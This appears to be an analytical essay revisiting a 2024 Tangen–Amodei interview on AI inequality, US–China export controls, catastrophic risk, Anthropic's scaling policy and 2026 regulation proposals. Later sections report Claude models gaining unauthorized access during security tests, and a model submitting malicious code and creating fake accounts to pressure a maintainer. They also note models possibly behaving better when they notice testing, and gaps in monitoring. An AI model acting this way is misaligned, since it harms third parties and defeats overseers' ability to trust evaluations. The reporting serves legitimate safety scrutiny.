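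Anthropic's growth since then hasn't done much to ease this worry, since a good part of it probably came from coding agents, which sell first to people who make software. NBIM is a customer outside Silicon Valley, but its staff are not the people Amodei feared would miss out. The hardware is concentrated too. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. These shares give some indication of who earns the money from running models and who could switch them off, but they don't measure access, since people in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Virginia.

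Amodei wanted AI to improve things that everybody uses, as a way to break out of the loop. New treatments could reach everyone if health systems distributed them well, and he thought education could help in the same way. He was also excited about government services. He said Americans nearly always have a bad experience with the tax authority or the vehicle licensing office, which makes them cynical about government. He conceded that Norway, which has already digitalized many of these services, was probably far better at providing them.

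Tangen asked several times whether the gap between rich and poor would be bigger or smaller in ten years. Amodei first said that it depended on what people chose to do. When pressed, he said he didn't know, but that the gap would grow if people weren't "extremely deliberate about it". This answer is more pessimistic than it sounds, because he also said that the market, left to itself, sends the technology to people who are already ahead. Governments also pay for much of health and education, so Anthropic can offer its models to these services but can't make the deliberate effort for them.

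He was firmer about corporate power. When Tangen asked about the risk of companies becoming more powerful than countries, Amodei agreed that it was real. He compared the present to the 19th century, when he thought new technology had also concentrated resources. He said democratic governments had to set "some basic rules of the road", in the right order and without stifling the industry, and companies "ultimately have to be accountable to democratic processes". He saw no other way. He did not discuss the fact that companies, including Anthropic, also try to influence the governments they answer to. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic called for tighter limits on exports to China in July 2026, a position that fits both its convictions and its commercial interests.

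### How far behind is China?

Amodei said that if AI systems outperform the best professionals at a wide range of tasks, those tasks will include military and intelligence work, and every state will try to use AI for them. He wanted cooperation and restraint where possible, but otherwise sided with the democracies, saying, "The idea of powerful AI plus autocracies terrifies me."

Tangen asked how far behind the autocracies were in AI. Amodei found it hard to say, but he thought limits on sending chips and equipment to Russia and China could keep them perhaps two or three years behind if the US government acted well. He added that even this didn't leave much margin.

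The lead over China has been much shorter than that. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. CAISI found a gap of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released that June, roughly matched a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier. At cyber tasks, it matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier.

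For a few weeks that summer the gap seemed to have closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September it was ninth, behind new American models. At the end of November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) said the gap might be as long as nine months.

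Other reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global gives 2.7%, from the AI Index, and China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, gives about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are compatible with a gap of several months, because a few points can represent a lot of progress on a test that most leading models nearly pass. The size of the gap also depends on the test. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test is probably the better guide, because the public problems may have been in the models' training data.

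None of these comparisons shows a gap close to two years, though they all use released models, and the strongest internal ones may be further apart. Amodei's estimate depended on the US acting well, so the short gap could mean either that he overrated export controls or that the US applied them badly.

### For and against export controls

There is good evidence that the US applied them badly, if the aim was to keep China short of chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). These were Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip, both powerful but not the most advanced. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The approved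 sales may not all have been completed, and Nvidia says its shipments were limited and have stopped. But Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, and Stewart cites trade data suggesting smugglers brought in another $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

Amodei strongly objects to chip sales to China, which he compared in Davos to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The case for controls follows from the scaling hypothesis. If more computing power makes models better, a country with less of it should fall behind. Chinese companies' behaviour supports this. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell them more than 3.4 million chips, and Chinese AI companies tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad when tighter rules looked likely in November 2026. They would be unlikely to do this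 if they could manage just as well without it.

But China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the US since 2022 and is still only months behind. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese companies that narrowed the gap by being more efficient. US agencies have accused six of them of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, and Anthropic makes the same complaint. To the extent that this complaint is right, limits on chips leave open one of the main ways China catches up, though they may still stop it from overtaking the US. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chips, and once it can, the US loses its leverage. Beijing calls the controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

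Even a six-month lead may help keep the best military systems in democratic hands, and a longer one would be better. But six months would give American companies very little time to be careful, because a company that slowed down for half a year would use up the whole lead.

American policy became stricter at the end of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, which the US is investigating for possibly diverting restricted chips to China. The Trump administration then blocked Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits were needed. Congress disagreed, and on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell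 Chip Sales to China*. One of them would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. If that ban passes, it will test Amodei's estimate better than the past two years have.

### Should Norway have its own model?

Tangen asked whether each country needed its own language model, and whether Norway, with five million people, should build one. Amodei said it might make sense for national security, but that democracies could instead pool their resources and build a very small number of very large models to protect one another. He had no strong opinion on which was better.

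He was more definite when Tangen asked whether Europe should worry about American control of AI. He drew an analogy with nuclear weapons, which he called provocative. France has its own even though its allies have them too, while other countries trust the US, Britain and France to protect them. He thought powerful models might work in a similar way. In his view, the number of models the democracies had mattered less than having a strong position relative to the autocracies.

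The analogy works for military uses of AI but less well for other uses. An ally's nuclear weapons can protect Norway without Norwegians operating them, but a language model is useful only to people who can use it. The company that runs the model, or that company's government, can cut off their access. NBIM's staff build tools with Claude, but no treaty guarantees them access.

Models also differ from bombs in that some companies give them away. Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that companies and governments could adapt it and run it on their own systems. A small country can therefore control a strong model without paying to train one, an option Amodei did not mention. But if Norway had wanted the best model it could run itself that summer, it would probably have had to get it from China. CAISI judged the Chinese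 model GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable model with published weights when it came out. It also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more readily than American models did, and warned that anyone who runs such a model on their own systems can get round its safeguards.

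## Which dangers did he put first, and how did he propose to limit them?

When Tangen asked what a catastrophic risk was, Amodei named two kinds and put neither first. Misuse risk is the danger that people use a model to do serious harm. His examples were biology, cyberattacks and election operations large enough to disrupt society. Autonomy risk is the danger that a model acts in harmful ways nobody intended. In 2024 this might only mean a model doing something unexpected, but he thought it would matter more as models began to act in the world.

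Tangen suggested that Amodei used to be gloomier about AI, and Amodei answered that the risks and the benefits both grow as the technology advances. Tangen then asked what he had seen in GPT-3 that worried him, and Amodei said his concern did not come from any particular model. He traced it to a 2016 paper he wrote with colleagues, some of whom later co-founded Anthropic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that neural networks are hard to predict because they are statistical systems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might learn to switch off its own vision if it were rewarded whenever it saw no mess.

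A robot like that is only a nuisance. Amodei became worried when his work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 convinced him of the scaling hypothesis, because it meant systems with this kind of fault would become powerful. "It's not going to be trivial to control it," he said.

Tangen also asked whether AI would affect the American election that November. Amodei said he was concerned, because people had been paid to produce political content in bulk in 2016 and AI could now do their work. He worried more that a flood of poor material would make voters doubt true things than that they would believe a particular fake. Anthropic banned the use of its models for electioneering and had never seen a very large operation, but he said he could speak only for its own models. An operator who wants to avoid notice can choose another company's model, so Anthropic's records are weak evidence of the total amount of such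 activity. Amodei admitted that even the effect of the 2016 operations was very hard to measure.

### What the scaling policy tested

Anthropic's main tool against both dangers was its responsible scaling policy (RSP). Whenever a new model used a certain amount more computing power than an older one, Anthropic tested the new one for both dangers.

For biology, Anthropic relied on outside specialists who also worked for the US government. The automated transcript calls their company "Griffin Biosciences", which is probably Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy. The specialists decided what knowledge, not available on the internet, would be worrying in a model, and then tested for it. Tangen asked whether a test might consist of asking for a virus that would wipe out the earth. Amodei said that was the idea, but a single answer mattered less than whether the model could help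 somebody through a whole harmful project over several weeks. This is a better test because a person who has the facts can still fail at the practical work, and continued advice from a model might help them past the failures. Each time, the specialists had reported that the new model was better than the last but not yet a serious concern.

The autonomy tests checked whether a model could train other models, obtain and use cloud computing accounts, sign up for other accounts and make payments. Amodei said such abilities would "unbind the model". A model that can rent its own computers could keep running where its developer can't switch it off. He said models were getting better at parts of these tasks but couldn't yet complete them.

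All of these tests measure what a model can do, which is the easier half of the problem. A model's aims hardly matter while it can't open an account, but once it can, its developer needs a reason to trust it other than its inability.

Amodei expected the concerns to start arising between 2025 and 2027, when he also expected the large economic benefits. He cautioned that he could not predict the future with certainty.

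### Looking inside the model

When Tangen asked whether Anthropic would build in a kill switch, Amodei described other remedies instead. To limit misuse, Anthropic would train its models to refuse dangerous requests and would monitor how people used the models. To limit autonomy risk, he proposed constitutional AI, in which the developer writes down values and principles and trains the model to follow them. He also proposed interpretability, which he hoped would let researchers correct a model as well as understand it.

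Amodei guessed that researchers understood about 3% of how models work. He based this on their search for features, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as hesitation or a genre of music. Researchers had found only a small fraction of these and didn't know how they interacted to produce behaviour. Amodei compared this to brain scans, which reveal something about a brain but can't explain exactly why a person did what they did. When Tangen asked whether understanding was growing faster than the models' complexity, Amodei said that Anthropic was putting a lot of resources into keeping pace.

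Nobody can say what that 3% would be now, but researchers have made progress on the interactions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it chose candidate rhymes before it began the line. When the researchers changed the chosen word, the model wrote a different line to fit. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

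Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) indicates that interpretability is still far from revealing a model's aims directly. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the details of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Interpretability can contribute to that assessment, but if it were mature, Anthropic would need the other three kinds of evidence much less.

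### What happened inside his window

Misuse reached the policy's threshold first. In May 2025, eleven months after the interview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the RSP had so far come into force mainly because of misuse. They put the risk from models' own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible".

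By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Monitoring was one of the remedies Amodei had named, but here it worked slowly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic found only in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

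Claude had been misinformed in those four cases, but that excuse is weaker for Claude Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested in July 2026. AISI asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

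In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI reports that it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, though when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. This fits Amodei's description of unintended autonomous behaviour, although the model was still pursuing a goal set by people rather than one of its own. Signing up for accounts was also on his 2024 list of abilities to test for.

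Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the attacks declined, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the cause is better training, the problem is shrinking, but if the models behave well because they notice the test, the problem may be as large as before and harder to see. The cause matters more than the incident itself because the whole scheme Amodei described to Tangen depends on tests.

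### METR's two reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

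Amodei's reassurance in Oslo had also been that the models couldn't do it yet. This kind of argument gets weaker with every new model, and two years later METR did not think Anthropic had a strong enough argument to replace it.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered AI that does AI research. This is a much more advanced form of an ability Anthropic was testing for in 2024, the ability to train other models. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger. Anthropic had revised that threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous risk report. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic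 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei's time frame has held up well. He said only that concerns might start to arise between 2025 and 2027, and both kinds of concern had arisen by the end of 2026.

### Law as the last step

Tangen asked whether companies could regulate themselves. Amodei described a sequence that starts with the race to the top, in which companies copy one another's voluntary policies and find out which precautions are necessary. Public pressure helps them reach a consensus. Once perhaps 80% of companies follow it, a law forces the other 20% to do the same and makes all of them tell the truth about what they are doing. He didn't think regulation was "good at coming up with a bunch of new concepts".

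His argument against acting early came from Anthropic's own experience. Within months of adopting the RSP, the company ran into questions nobody had thought of when writing it, such as when Anthropic could run A/B tests, which compare versions of a model. Anthropic could simply amend the policy. If an outside body had written the rules and changing them was complicated, they might have been burdensome without protecting anyone, and people might have concluded that the talk of catastrophe was nonsense.

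He therefore said little for or against the AI laws of the time. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but many details were still open, and he thought a lot would depend on them. Parts of a safety bill before California's legislature closely resembled an RSP. He said something like the bill could be good at some point, but wondered whether it came too early. For domestic rules, he pointed to the model of cars and aeroplanes, where everyone accepts both the economic value and the need for basic safety tests.

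California later did roughly what he recommended. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The leading companies had already published frameworks, so the law mostly made existing practice mandatory.

The problem with this sequence is that a company can withdraw a voluntary policy before any law requires it. Anthropic's original RSP committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. One argument for dropping them is that a company that stops alone may only hand its lead to less careful rivals. But the commitment to pause was the most demanding promise in the policy, not a forgotten detail like the A/B tests,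 and Anthropic removed it as its models approached the capabilities it was meant to address. Its removal also affects what a later law would contain. If legislators copy what most companies already do, they will not find a promise to pause, because the company that wrote the first policy no longer makes one.

### The change of mind in 2026

In 2026, Amodei abandoned his view that law should come last. That June, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency rules, and wrote that such measures "are not enough". Wheatley (2026) reported the new position in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

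Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, summarizes them, and they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers must test models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
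- Outside evaluators must work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- If a model passes a set level of capability without matching gains in safety and security, the company may not train or deploy it.

Mandatory testing is close to what he told Tangen about aeroplanes. The power over internal training goes further, because a model that helps build its successor could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas an aircraft is mostly dangerous once it flies.

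The waiting period breaks most clearly with his old sequence, because no consensus of companies had tried it first. Parekh thinks Amodei is the first head of a leading AI company to propose it. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait hardly affects a company that produces a new generation of models every six months, but it would matter if AI research sped up so much that a new generation could follow within days. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six.

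Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow 26 generations a year. During the wait, the company can keep using its older models for research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found this offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks, while the wait Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

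Anthropic also made larger sacrifices. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

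These steps require Anthropic to give something up, which its policy did not in 2024. They also go slightly further than its stock market filing, in which Anthropic said it would slow its strongest models only if others did too. They are still experiments that Anthropic can end at any time.

Amodei opposes a full stop. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. The rest of Amodei's essay depends on that point. Slowing down to be careful is the right policy if careful work can make the risk very small, but if nobody yet knows how to control such systems, a slower pace helps only if someone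 learns how in time.

### Who does the checking

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and METR's November review was based on that kind of close access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, some have close social ties to people at AI companies, and any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, but it redacted nothing and the review was harsh, so METR can evidently criticize Anthropic. But a bank supervisor can also give orders, which METR can't do unless a law like the one Amodei proposes gives evaluators that power.

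Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected in September to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei now partly agrees. In his November essay, he warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. It is generally reasonable to suspect that a leading company wants rules to hold back its rivals, but this suspicion fits the waiting period less well, because the company with the most capable model would have to wait first.

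Amodei also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas, and he wants people to be able to sue companies for harm caused by carelessness even if the companies complied with the law. In 2024 he feared rules that would be hard to change. Fifty states with their own rules could produce some of those, but he now considers delay the greater danger. Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton expects that the White House may not welcome any bill they pass.
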